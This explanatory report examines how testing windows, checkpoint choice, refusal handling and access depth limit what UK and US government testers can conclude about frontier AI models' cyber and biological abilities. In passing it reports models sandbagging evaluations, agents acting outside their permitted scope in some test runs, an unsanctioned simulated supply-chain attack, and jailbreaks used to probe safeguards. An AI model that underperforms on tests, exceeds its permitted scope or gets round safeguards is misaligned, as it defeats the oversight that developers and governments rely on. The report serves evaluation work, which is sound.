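# How testing windows, checkpoint choice and access depth limit government testing of AI models

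## What government testers check before a model is released

In pre-release testing, a government body gets temporary access to a new AI model from the company that built it, runs experiments on it and reports the results to its own government and the company. The testing concentrates on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Testers look for abilities that could help someone do great harm, for example by breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. They also probe the safeguards that limit such misuse: refusals the model learns in training, classifiers (separate programs that block harmful content) and monitoring of user accounts.

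Companies take part in testing by agreement. In practice, they largely decide which version of the model testers get, which safeguards are on, how far testers can see into the system, which documents they receive, and how long the testing window (the period before release when outsiders can use the model) lasts. Each of these choices affects what testers can conclude.

### The two institutes and their agreements

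The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which its staff wrote before the renaming, names four areas of testing: misuse, chiefly chemical, biological and cyber; effects on society; the ability of AI agents to act on their own in ways that limit human oversight; and the strength of safeguards. In their view, a test could offer a snapshot of a model's abilities and weaknesses, an independent check on the company's statements about it, and feedback the company could use. They thought the science was too young for a test to serve as "certification", a confident assurance that a system is safe.

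The British institute cannot legally compel a company to share a model and relies on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The large developers have mostly cooperated so far. According to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in July 2026 that the institute had pre-release access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and he did not rule out legislation. Access also depends on the US government. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and access resumed after 17 days.

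The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It became CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026 it had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The agreements and most of the published test results predate that change and use the name CAISI.

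On 5 May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements, announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, cover evaluation of models before public release, further assessment afterwards, and joint research. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that evaluators can see what the models can do without those restrictions. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match the Trump administration's priorities.

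NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of these agreements. It announced no right to a particular version of a model, a minimum testing window or a company's internal records, and no power to delay a release after a bad result. A developer can grant any of these once and refuse the next time. Outsiders also find the terms hard to check. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices, which raises a question about the centre's independence.

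Separately, six companies signed an accord with President Trump that autumn on internal controls and independent audits. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball interprets the accord as a decision to stay with self-regulation. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Auditors of internal controls examine a company, whereas UK AISI and CAISI mostly examine a model.

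### What a safety framework commits a developer to

The claims worth checking come mainly from developers. A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The framework names capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. It focuses on severe harm, by which OpenAI means an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each area has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. A model that reaches High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to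 release it, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough.

A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and write "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a software flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about, and a hardened system is one that its owners have strengthened against attack. The second condition is that the model can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a general goal.

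Either condition is enough for a Critical rating, so a developer needs grounds for ruling out both before it places a model below Critical. OpenAI also does not specify how many systems count as "many" or how well defended a target must be. It applies the definition through two kinds of test. Automated evaluations have "indicative thresholds", which are scores set in advance to signal that a model may have crossed the line. "Deep dives", such as expert attacks on the model or laboratory studies, then check whether the automated results mean what they seem to mean. A panel of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs this evidence and makes what the framework calls a holistic judgment. An outside tester with the same model and the same scores could therefore reach a different verdict without either side having made a mistake.

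OpenAI published three findings against this threshold in 2026. In April, its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) rated the model High in cybersecurity "but below Critical". This is a below-threshold determination, a developer's finding that a model has not reached a given capability threshold. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out Critical for a coming model, Astra. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, and it released the model two days later with stronger safeguards. The August wording places the burden of proof differently from the April wording. OpenAI paused internal activities with Astra that fell short of its tightened security controls before it had established that the model met the threshold.

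### Four claims about adherence

Adherence means that the developer did what it committed to do in its safety framework. A company that says it has adhered is usually making several claims, which need different kinds of evidence.

A claim that a model is below a threshold is a claim that it lacks a certain ability. To rule out Critical for GPT-5.5, OpenAI had the model search for flaws in widely deployed, hardened software projects and try to exploit them, with a large amount of computing power for each attempt. The model produced no working exploit of critical severity against any of the projects in their standard configurations. An outside tester with access to the model and enough time can repeat this kind of experiment or design a harder one.

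Once a model has crossed a threshold, its safeguards must be judged sufficient or not. Under OpenAI's framework, the company can argue that they are sufficient on several grounds: the model refuses harmful requests and resists jailbreaks (inputs that get round its refusals), monitors catch malicious users before they do too much damage, or only trusted people have access. Testers can attack the refusals and the classifiers directly, for instance by looking for a universal jailbreak, a single attack that defeats the safeguards across a whole class of harmful requests. It is much harder to check from a test account how quickly an enforcement team acts or how well customers are vetted. The Safety Advisory Group also takes into account the risk that other companies' models already pose, so its verdict on the same safeguards could change even if the model does not.

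A developer can also claim that it followed the procedure it promised. Under OpenAI's framework, every covered model goes through automated evaluations before deployment, and the Safety Advisory Group receives the results in a written report and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The evidence that these steps were followed is in documents, dates and people's recollections. Experiments on the model provide little evidence, because a model can be harmless or dangerous whether or not the company followed every step. Government testing is barely part of the promised procedure. OpenAI undertakes to bring in third parties to evaluate capabilities only if it judges that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible", so it could release a model with no government test and still follow its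 framework fully.

The Astra case shows how much the timing of a company's statements can matter. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after saying that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it "will evolve" the framework. An expectation is weaker than a promise, and OpenAI did publish new security requirements in the meantime. But experiments on Astra would not help anyone judge whether the company kept to its own rules in those weeks, which would require its drafts and minutes.

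The remaining claim is that the framework's conditions were met during internal deployment, which is the use of a model inside the company that made it, before or without public release. When a model is rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model acting against its developers' intentions, before any large-scale internal deployment. From 7 August it also required monitoring whenever Astra ran with tools inside the company. A tester who receives the finished model weeks later cannot tell from it whether those monitors were running.

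Testing a model therefore gives the most direct evidence about its abilities and the safeguards that users encounter. It can give at most a hint about the company's procedures and internal use of the model, for example if testers easily bring out an ability that the company's own evaluations missed.

### What has to hold for a test to count

When a government body checks a developer's conclusion that a model is below a threshold, whether its results are relevant to that conclusion depends on four conditions.

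Testers must have the same version of a model that the public gets. Companies save a model repeatedly during training, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. The one they release is the launch checkpoint. Training often continues while outsiders are testing. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave CAISI what it describes as a "representative launch checkpoint" and another checkpoint with reduced refusals on biology. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, worked on two pre-release checkpoints that differed slightly from the model OpenAI deployed, and it planned to rerun its evaluations on the final one. UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and resemble the upcoming release, but it concedes that nobody has settled how to define or measure the resemblance.

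Testers must also know the model's settings. A model may refuse a request it is able to carry out, so UK AISI asks for a helpful-only model, trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful requests, alongside the version for release. Companies sometimes supply a reduced-refusal model instead, which refuses less than the released one, often in a single domain. Other settings matter as much. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run with more computation in parallel. On a multiple-choice test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, not counting refusals, GPT-5.5 scored below the expert baseline of 80% and GPT-5.5 Pro scored just above it, at 81.67%. The baseline is not a capability threshold, but a tester who used only the ordinary setting would have concluded that the model fell below it.

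Settings can also mislead in the opposite direction. When UK AISI ran cyber tests in July 2026, it allowed internet access and disabled the developers' cyber classifiers to measure maximum ability, and eWEEK cautions that the results therefore apply only loosely to ordinary customers. How many settings a tester can verify or change depends on the depth of access. Black-box access provides only the model's outputs, grey-box access adds some internals or the ability to train the model further, and white-box access covers everything, including the weights (the numbers that make up the model) and the gradients used to adjust them during training.

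Testing also involves elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. It includes rewording prompts, adjusting parameters, fine-tuning the model on examples from the domain, getting past safeguards, and building a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. OpenAI says it aims to approximate what a determined adversary could extract, using the most capable settings, a version of the model that very rarely refuses on safety grounds, and the best scaffolds available. It still regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". UK AISI wrote that its own methods had a long way to go before it could claim to come close to what a well-motivated actor would achieve.

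Finally, testers need enough trials. In those July 2026 tests, UK AISI recorded agents taking actions outside their permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. If an event has probability *p* in each independent run, the probability of not seeing it in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Assuming for simplicity that every run had the same 8% chance, a tester who stopped after 10 runs would have had a 43% chance of seeing no such behaviour, and would have needed about 35 runs to reduce that chance to 5%.

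The same arithmetic gives a rule of thumb for abilities. If a model fails in all of *n* runs, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below roughly 3/*n*, so after 100 straight failures the rate could still be nearly 3%. Whether that is reassuring depends on the threat. An attacker who can easily make a thousand attempts will almost certainly succeed at a task that the model manages once in a hundred. This problem is worst for expert red teaming, in which specialists probe a model by hand, since UK AISI reports that its experts usually test each scenario only once. Extra trials also cannot make up for poor elicitation, because a thousand runs with a clumsy scaffold give a precise estimate only of how the model does with that scaffold.

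### Why the evidence is one-sided

A model that breaks into a hardened system during a test clearly has the ability to do so, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that the ability is absent. The prompts or scaffold may have been poor, or the testers may have allowed too few runs or too little time. The model might also have held back. OpenAI's framework calls this sandbagging, where a model performs differently in evaluations than it would under real conditions.

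Bayes' rule, which governs how evidence should change a probability, quantifies the asymmetry. Let β be the probability that the test misses an ability the model has. Ignoring grading errors, a model without the ability always fails, so after a failure the odds that the model has the ability equal the earlier odds multiplied by β. Suppose a tester starts at odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. A failure lowers the probability to about 11% if the test misses the ability half the time, and to about 1% if it misses it one time in twenty. Both tests give the same result, "the model did not succeed", but the value of that result depends almost entirely on β. All four conditions affect β, and testers rarely have a good estimate of it. UK AISI lists as an open question to what extent its quicker tests produce false negatives, missing abilities that its longer tests would find.

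Successes are far more informative than failures, because a model without the ability will hardly ever produce a working exploit by luck. OpenAI's case for placing Astra at Critical rested partly on such successes. The model built a chain of exploits that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox (the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer) and ran commands on the machine.

Some successful results need further checking. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures how well a model can write exploits for known vulnerabilities, but the company worried about contamination, meaning that benchmark material may have been in the model's training data. It therefore built a new test set from 20 high-severity flaws disclosed more recently. To avoid a related error, UK AISI tunes its prompts on different tasks from the ones it uses to score the model. Even an uncontaminated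 success shows only that the model can do that task under those conditions, and a threshold that refers to "many" systems requires success on more than one.

Tests of safeguards are lopsided in the same way, with the roles reversed. A working jailbreak proves that the safeguard can fail, but a week of failed attempts shows only that these attackers did not find one in that time. Government testers can most directly address the claims that a model is below a threshold and that its safeguards suffice. A test can therefore refute either claim outright but can give it only partial support. Developers have an interest in both claims, since a model below the threshold escapes the stronger requirements and a model with sufficient safeguards can go on sale.

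In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI reports that CAISI's tests gave no sign of "a broad increase" in the biological abilities that matter for national security, compared with an earlier helpful-only model, GPT-5. OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.5 as High in biology. CAISI's finding, as worded, is only an absence of evidence for an increase over another OpenAI model, and does not show whether GPT-5.5 fell short of Critical in biology.

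## Finding out which version of the model was tested

A product name such as "GPT-5.5" can cover several saved versions of a model, and a test result applies only to the version tested. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking skills, shows how much this can matter. In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the model's results on two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must attack from start to finish. The Last Ones imitates a company network and has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It did not complete Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control system.

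The institute then received a newer checkpoint of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May. The Decoder reported in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* that Anthropic's partner companies had been using the newer checkpoint since 7 April. The institute's first published results therefore described a weaker model than the one these companies already had, and in April the institute did not state which checkpoint it had tested.

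With only ten attempts per version, two versions of equal ability would differ by three or more successes about one time in four, so the range results alone do not prove that the model had improved. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) provides better evidence by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. On that index, the early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5, while the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend in AI cyber ability (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). According to Epoch AI, commentators who had concluded that Mythos Preview was barely better than GPT-5.5 were partly relying on scores from the early checkpoint.

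### What changes between a checkpoint and the launch

Developers often continue reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when it succeeds at a task, until shortly before release. More of this training usually raises scores on long tasks, because the model learns to try different strategies and recover from mistakes. A test on an early checkpoint therefore tends to understate what the released model can do.

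Safety training can raise or lower a test score. A model that learns to refuse dangerous requests also refuses some test questions, and a grader may count each refusal as a wrong answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 65% on the multiple-choice laboratory test when refusals counted as wrong and 83.8% when they counted as right. The true figure lies between the two. Developers also train models to stop refusing harmless requests, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5, and this can raise a score even if the model has learned nothing new about the subject.

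A developer can also change a model's behaviour without further training by editing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's first message. OpenAI used to add cautious prompting to stop its models from overwriting users' files, but it trained GPT-5.6 to be cautious instead. Anyone who tested an earlier model without that prompting would have seen it act less carefully than it did for customers. Cautious instructions can also lower a model's score on tasks that reward boldness, such as hacking.

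Test scores also depend on how much reasoning the model does before it answers. On OpenAI's test of biochemistry knowledge, GPT-5.5 scored 32.3%, 1.4 points above GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.3%. The change of setting therefore raised the score about five times as much as the change of model.

When a developer finds that a model is below a threshold, the changes to worry about are those that raise its ability after the test. For example, a tester who had only the early Mythos checkpoint would have recorded that the model could not complete the Cooling Tower range, but the version companies were using could.

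### What the developers' phrases commit them to

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card uses several terms for the versions of the model that OpenAI tested or supplied to others. OpenAI used "final checkpoints" in its own tests of whether the model could speed up AI research. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, had "a representative checkpoint of the final model". UK AISI and CAISI each received a "representative launch checkpoint" and one with reduced refusals. SecureBio received "pre-release checkpoints".

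"Final" is the strongest of these terms, because it means that training was over. "Representative" means only that the tested version resembles the released one. OpenAI does not say how it measured the resemblance, what had changed, or how large a difference would make a checkpoint unrepresentative. "Launch" suggests that the checkpoint was close to release but does not rule out later training. "Pre-release" is the least specific, since it covers every version before the public one. SecureBio's results are nonetheless easier to interpret than the government results, because OpenAI gives the test dates (2 to 9 April, two weeks before release) and says that the tested model differed slightly from the released one.

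OpenAI wrote only that it had given UK AISI "early access" to GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family it released in July 2026. The phrase refers to when the institute had access and does not specify which version it had.

The most informative wording so far is in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers an August update to the same family. OpenAI ran its cyber tests on "near-final, representative checkpoints" and said it had introduced no "net-new training designed to advance cyber capabilities" between those checkpoints and the launch models. Somebody with access to the training records could check this claim, but it is narrow. It would still be true if OpenAI had continued training the model to write better code or to work longer without help. UK AISI thinks cyber ability increasingly arises this way, as a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, according to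 The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI's claim therefore leaves out what may be the main way cyber ability grows.

### The GPT-5.5 scores

Four published accounts give UK AISI's results for GPT-5.5, and no two fully agree. The "expert tasks" are the hardest of the institute's capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text.

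| Account | Expert tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 system card, April | 66.7% ± 15.9 points | 1 of 10 |
| The Decoder, summarising UK AISI's own report | 71.4% | 2 of 10 |
| UK AISI, May | not given | 3 of 10 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 system card, July | 85.0% ± 11.6 points | 2 of 10 |

The first two rows are the closest in time, and the gap between them is probably not due to the token budget, which caps how many tokens (word fragments) a model may read and write in one attempt. OpenAI gives a budget of 100 million tokens for the range, and The Decoder describes a chart of the institute's results that runs to the same limit. For the expert tasks, OpenAI gives 50 million. The Decoder gives no figure, but GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% in both accounts, which suggests that the tasks and the budget were the same.

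Extra runs don't explain the difference well either, at least if the institute simply added them to the old ones, because both accounts report the range results out of ten attempts. The expert scores also seem to rest on equal numbers of attempts. OpenAI separately reports that GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% ± 12.9 points of the tasks at least once in five tries, which exactly matches 19 successes on 21 tasks with a standard 95% interval. Five tries at each of 21 tasks make 105 attempts, so the two expert scores, 66.7% and 71.4%, correspond to 70 and 75 successes, a difference of five.

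The remaining possible explanations for the difference are a different checkpoint, a new batch of runs or a regrading of the old ones. OpenAI had given the institute two checkpoints, and the system card does not specify which one produced the published scores. Neither OpenAI nor The Decoder explains the difference, so the cause is unknown.

The 4.7-point gap may not reflect any difference in the model, because it is well inside the margin of 15.9 points. On the range, a model with a true success rate of 20% would have a 77% chance of completing one, two or three out of ten attempts. Mythos Preview's expert score also moved by a similar amount in the other direction, from 73% in the institute's April post to 68.6% in The Decoder's summary of the GPT-5.5 report.

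The May figure of 3 of 10 may be for a different variant of the model. The Decoder calls the OpenAI model "GPT-5.5-Cyber" in its description of the accompanying chart, but UK AISI calls it just "GPT-5.5" in its text.

The July figure is harder to explain by chance. Its margins and those for GPT-5.6 Sol fit a set of 20 tasks, so the institute seems to have dropped one. Removing a task that GPT-5.5 always failed would raise its success rate from 70 in 105 attempts to 70 in 100, or from 75 in 105 to 75 in 100, both well below 85%. The rest of the increase must come from other replaced tasks, a larger budget, better elicitation or a newer version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI notes in the July card that its comparison values for older models come from "recent snapshots", but it doesn't say whether this applies to scores that UK AISI supplied.

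All four accounts support UK AISI's judgement that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, because a single complete run of The Last Ones is enough to support it. The accounts differ more on how fast models are improving. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.0% on the expert tasks, 10 points above the July figure for GPT-5.5 and 28 points above the April one. A government using these scores to judge how fast cyber ability was growing would get very different answers from two system cards published eleven weeks apart.

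### Updates after launch

A model can change after its release. GPT-5.5 Instant, the quick-answering version of GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT, was updated in May and June 2026. On an OpenAI safety test covering requests for gore, the original version scored 0.604 out of 1, the May version 0.797 and the June version 0.827.

After the August update, two versions of GPT-5.6 were in use under the same name. ChatGPT moved to new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, while Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and ChatGPT Work kept the July versions. OpenAI's documentation distinguishes them by month. Before the July release, UK AISI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol completed The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts, and this result belongs to the July line. OpenAI reports no outside test of the August versions.

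OpenAI did repeat many of its own tests, and where it compares the two versions of Sol, their abilities look similar. The score on a protein-binding task fell from 7.6% in July to 5.3% in August, and the score on a DNA design task fell from 13.7% to 12.6%. Scores on both tasks were far below the levels OpenAI treats as a warning sign. It skipped a third biology test because the first two had already decided the result under its majority rule. It also skipped the tests of AI self-improvement, reasoning that the new Sol performed much like the old one on several general intelligence evaluations.

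The cyber evidence is thinner. In July, OpenAI relied on VulnLMP, which tests whether a model can find exploitable flaws in hardened software, to place GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical. It lists VulnLMP among the cyber evaluations for the August update but gives no result for it. It places the August versions below Critical because their measured abilities resemble those of the July models, so the August determination depends partly on the July evidence and on how well results on the easier tests track results on VulnLMP. That may well be sound for a small update, but after a series of small updates, each compared only with the one before, a model could differ greatly from the last version that anyone tested thoroughly.

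Outside testers may not get access to the next version. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to include a version identifier in every published result. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Anthropic gave it the same name as the model it had released that June, so users had to tell the two apart by the date in the technical identifier. When a developer reuses a name, testers can at least choose a distinct label themselves. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) call one of the models they tested "Claude Opus 4.5 Preview" and explain that it was a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5.

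A better identifier would be a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short string computed from the weights file that changes if any part of the file does. If the hashes of the tested and released versions match, the weights are identical. Testers with black-box access never see the weights, so the developer would have to compute the hashes. A hash also doesn't cover the system prompt, reasoning setting or token limit, so a useful identifier has to record those as well. If two hashes differ, they don't show how much the model has changed.

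To find that out, testers can repeat part of the test on the launch checkpoint. This is sometimes called a bridging test, and SecureBio's planned rerun is an example. Testers can run one after release if necessary, though a version with full safeguards may refuse some of the tasks. How many attempts they need follows from a standard formula. To detect a change in success rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂ with 80% power (an 80% chance of noticing a real change), at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs

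*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

attempts. For a fall from 60% to 50%, the bracket is 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49 and the squared difference is 0.01, which gives about 385 attempts per version. A rise from 60% to 70% needs slightly fewer, about 350. With the 105 attempts behind the April scores, testers could count on detecting only a difference of about 18 points.

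The formula treats every attempt as independent, but if testers give both versions the same tasks, differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out and they need fewer attempts. Judging by the error margin on GPT-5.5's April score, about 180 attempts per version, or eight or nine per task, would be enough to detect a 10-point change. That would show only whether performance on those particular tasks had changed. The ranges use far more tokens, up to 100 million an attempt. Detecting even a doubling of the success rate from 30% to 60%, as the two Mythos checkpoints seemed to show, takes about 40 attempts per version, four times as many as UK AISI made.

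Tasks that the tested checkpoint always solved cannot reveal an increase in capability, and UK AISI reports that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview already succeed on nearly all of its longest narrow tasks. A bridging test should include tasks of middling difficulty, which are best for measuring a shift, and tasks the earlier checkpoint failed. Three completed runs of Cooling Tower were enough to overturn the earlier result.

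The last remedy is for the developer to sign a statement of what changed between the tested version and the released one. It would list any further training and its purpose, changes to the system prompt and default settings, and the developer's own scores for both versions. OpenAI's sentence about "net-new training" provides some of this, but no named person signed it and it covers only training aimed at cyber ability. Testers cannot confirm such a statement by experimenting on the model. The outside auditors whom six developers have agreed to hire could compare it with training logs, if their remit extends that far. The statement should list the changes themselves, not only the developer's opinion that they were unimportant, because a developer can sincerely but wrongly believe that a final round of coding training did not improve a model's hacking skills.

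## Testing with refusals reduced and testing the model as released

Testers need to know which safeguards were running during a test, as well as which checkpoint they tested. A company can remove trained refusals, classifiers or account monitoring for a tester, and what the test measures depends on which safeguards remain.

### Three ways to remove safeguards

A developer can make a helpful-only model by leaving refusals out of the last stages of training, or by training a finished model further until it stops refusing. Testers use this version to find out what the model can do and judge whether it has reached a capability threshold. The result also matters if someone steals the weights, because a thief can run the model without the company's classifiers and train the refusals away.

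Developers make reduced-refusal models, such as the biology model OpenAI gave CAISI, in similar ways but without removing every refusal. Such a model can show what the released model can do, but only in the chosen subject and only to the extent that its refusals are actually gone.

The classifiers are separate programs, so switching them off requires no training and leaves the model's weights, refusals and habits unchanged. UK AISI can disable them as a "trusted testing partner", according to its *Incident Report* of August 2026. Testing without them shows what the released model attempts when nothing outside it intervenes, which is the reason UK AISI gave for turning them off on Astra in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). It is a weaker test of ability, because the model may still refuse.

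A helpful-only model is the wrong choice for tests of conduct, because training a model to comply with everything removes the behaviour that testers want to observe. Souly and colleagues looked for sabotage by models and confirmed none, but two Claude models frequently refused the tasks. Those refusals are a result in a test of conduct, though they would be missing data in a test of ability. They also left fewer finished tasks in which sabotage could have appeared.

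To learn what a user can get from a product, testers need the released model with every safeguard on, but its behavior can vary from user to user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company trained Astra to be able to refuse more when a user is flagged as potentially high risk. A tester who sends hundreds of dangerous requests from one account may be flagged too, and could then be testing a stricter model than the one most customers have.

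Developers' own safety scores often leave out some safeguards too. OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's conversation turns might break its harassment policy, but that estimate covered only the model. It expected a lower rate in the product, where other safeguards would catch some of the violations.

### How refusals distort a capability score

Refusals can substantially lower a model's test score. On OpenAI's 60-question multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, below the 80% expert baseline that OpenAI uses as its indicative threshold. When OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as successes, the score was 90.00%.

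Astra got 38 of 60 questions right and declined to answer another 16 fully. It would have needed 10 of those 16 to reach 80%. Guessing at random among the four choices would have given it about four, and doing as well as it did on the questions it answered would have given it about 14. Astra therefore probably reaches the expert baseline, but neither published score proves it.

The 90% figure is an upper bound because it counts every question Astra declined as correct, and a model would be unlikely to get all of them right. But it is an upper bound only on the score in this run. Better prompting might have produced right answers to some of the six questions Astra got wrong, and OpenAI's method of detecting refusals might have missed some evasive answers. OpenAI's general description of its evaluations as a lower bound still holds, because it concerns everything other than refusals that might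 lower a model's score.

Counting refusals as successes makes testers less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it is a bad way to compare models, because a model that refused every question would score 100%. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some scores mostly to safety training. The raw score, however, can understate the ability of a model that refuses often. On the same laboratory test, GPT-5.4's raw score of 65% was slightly higher than Astra's, but its score with refusals counted as right, 83.8%, was clearly lower.

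SecureBio, the nonprofit that also tested GPT-5.5, uses a third method and leaves the refused questions out altogether. If *a* is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly and *r* is the share that it refuses, the three possible scores are

- *a*, with refusals counted as wrong;
- *a*/(1 − *r*), with refusals left out;
- *a* + *r*, with refusals counted as right.

The gaps between these scores grow as a model refuses more. The table gives all three scores for the four tests that OpenAI uses for its High threshold in biology. OpenAI published the first and last scores, and the middle one can be calculated from them if OpenAI marked every refusal as wrong.

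| Test | Indicative threshold | Refusals wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 60.2% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 43.1% | 45.37% |
| Practical laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 86.4% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 57.0% | 63.46% |

Astra passes three of the four thresholds when refusals count as right and two when they count as wrong, so the choice of method changes the outcome on only one test. OpenAI treats the model as High based on the three passes.

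Leaving refusals out assumes that the model would have done as well on the questions it refused as on those it answered. That may be false, because refused questions tend to be more dangerous and may also be more specialised. SecureBio reported 57.8% for Astra on its virology test, which appears to use the same questions as OpenAI's. The two organisations' scores could differ by several points entirely because of the marking.

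### Whether removing refusals changes ability

Testing a version that does not refuse avoids the marking problem, but only if that version is as capable as the released one. OpenAI ran both on its new biology tests for the Critical threshold, and neither did better on every test. The standard Astra scored 0.40 on predicting how mutations change a human protein, and the helpful-only version scored 0.35. On predicting whether viruses can enter cells, the standard version scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version 0.45. The helpful-only version also did slightly better on a third test, predicting mutations in viruses that infect bacteria. All the scores missed OpenAI's indicative thresholds, so the differences did not affect its verdict.

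If the versions differed only in refusals, the helpful-only one should have scored at least as well each time, apart from chance, which may well explain gaps this small. But the training that removes refusals can also damage other skills, and a developer may create the helpful-only version before the final training that improves the released model. Either would make a helpful-only test understate the released model's ability. For the protein test, OpenAI reported the higher of the two scores. This is a sensible precaution when the aim is to rule out an ability, though the higher of two noisy scores is slightly inflated on average.

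To measure how much capability a model lost when its refusals were reduced, testers can give both versions harmless tasks that need the same skills as the dangerous ones, such as questions about ordinary laboratory protocols, which neither version should refuse. If the helpful-only version scores 5 points lower on the harmless tasks, it probably falls short by a similar amount on the dangerous ones. Testers need only the outputs of both versions to do this.

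Testing a helpful-only version can also help explain an odd result. On an older test of predicting which proteins bind to a target, Astra scored 0.0%, while the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. The helpful-only Astra also scored 0.0%, so refusals are unlikely to have caused the low score.

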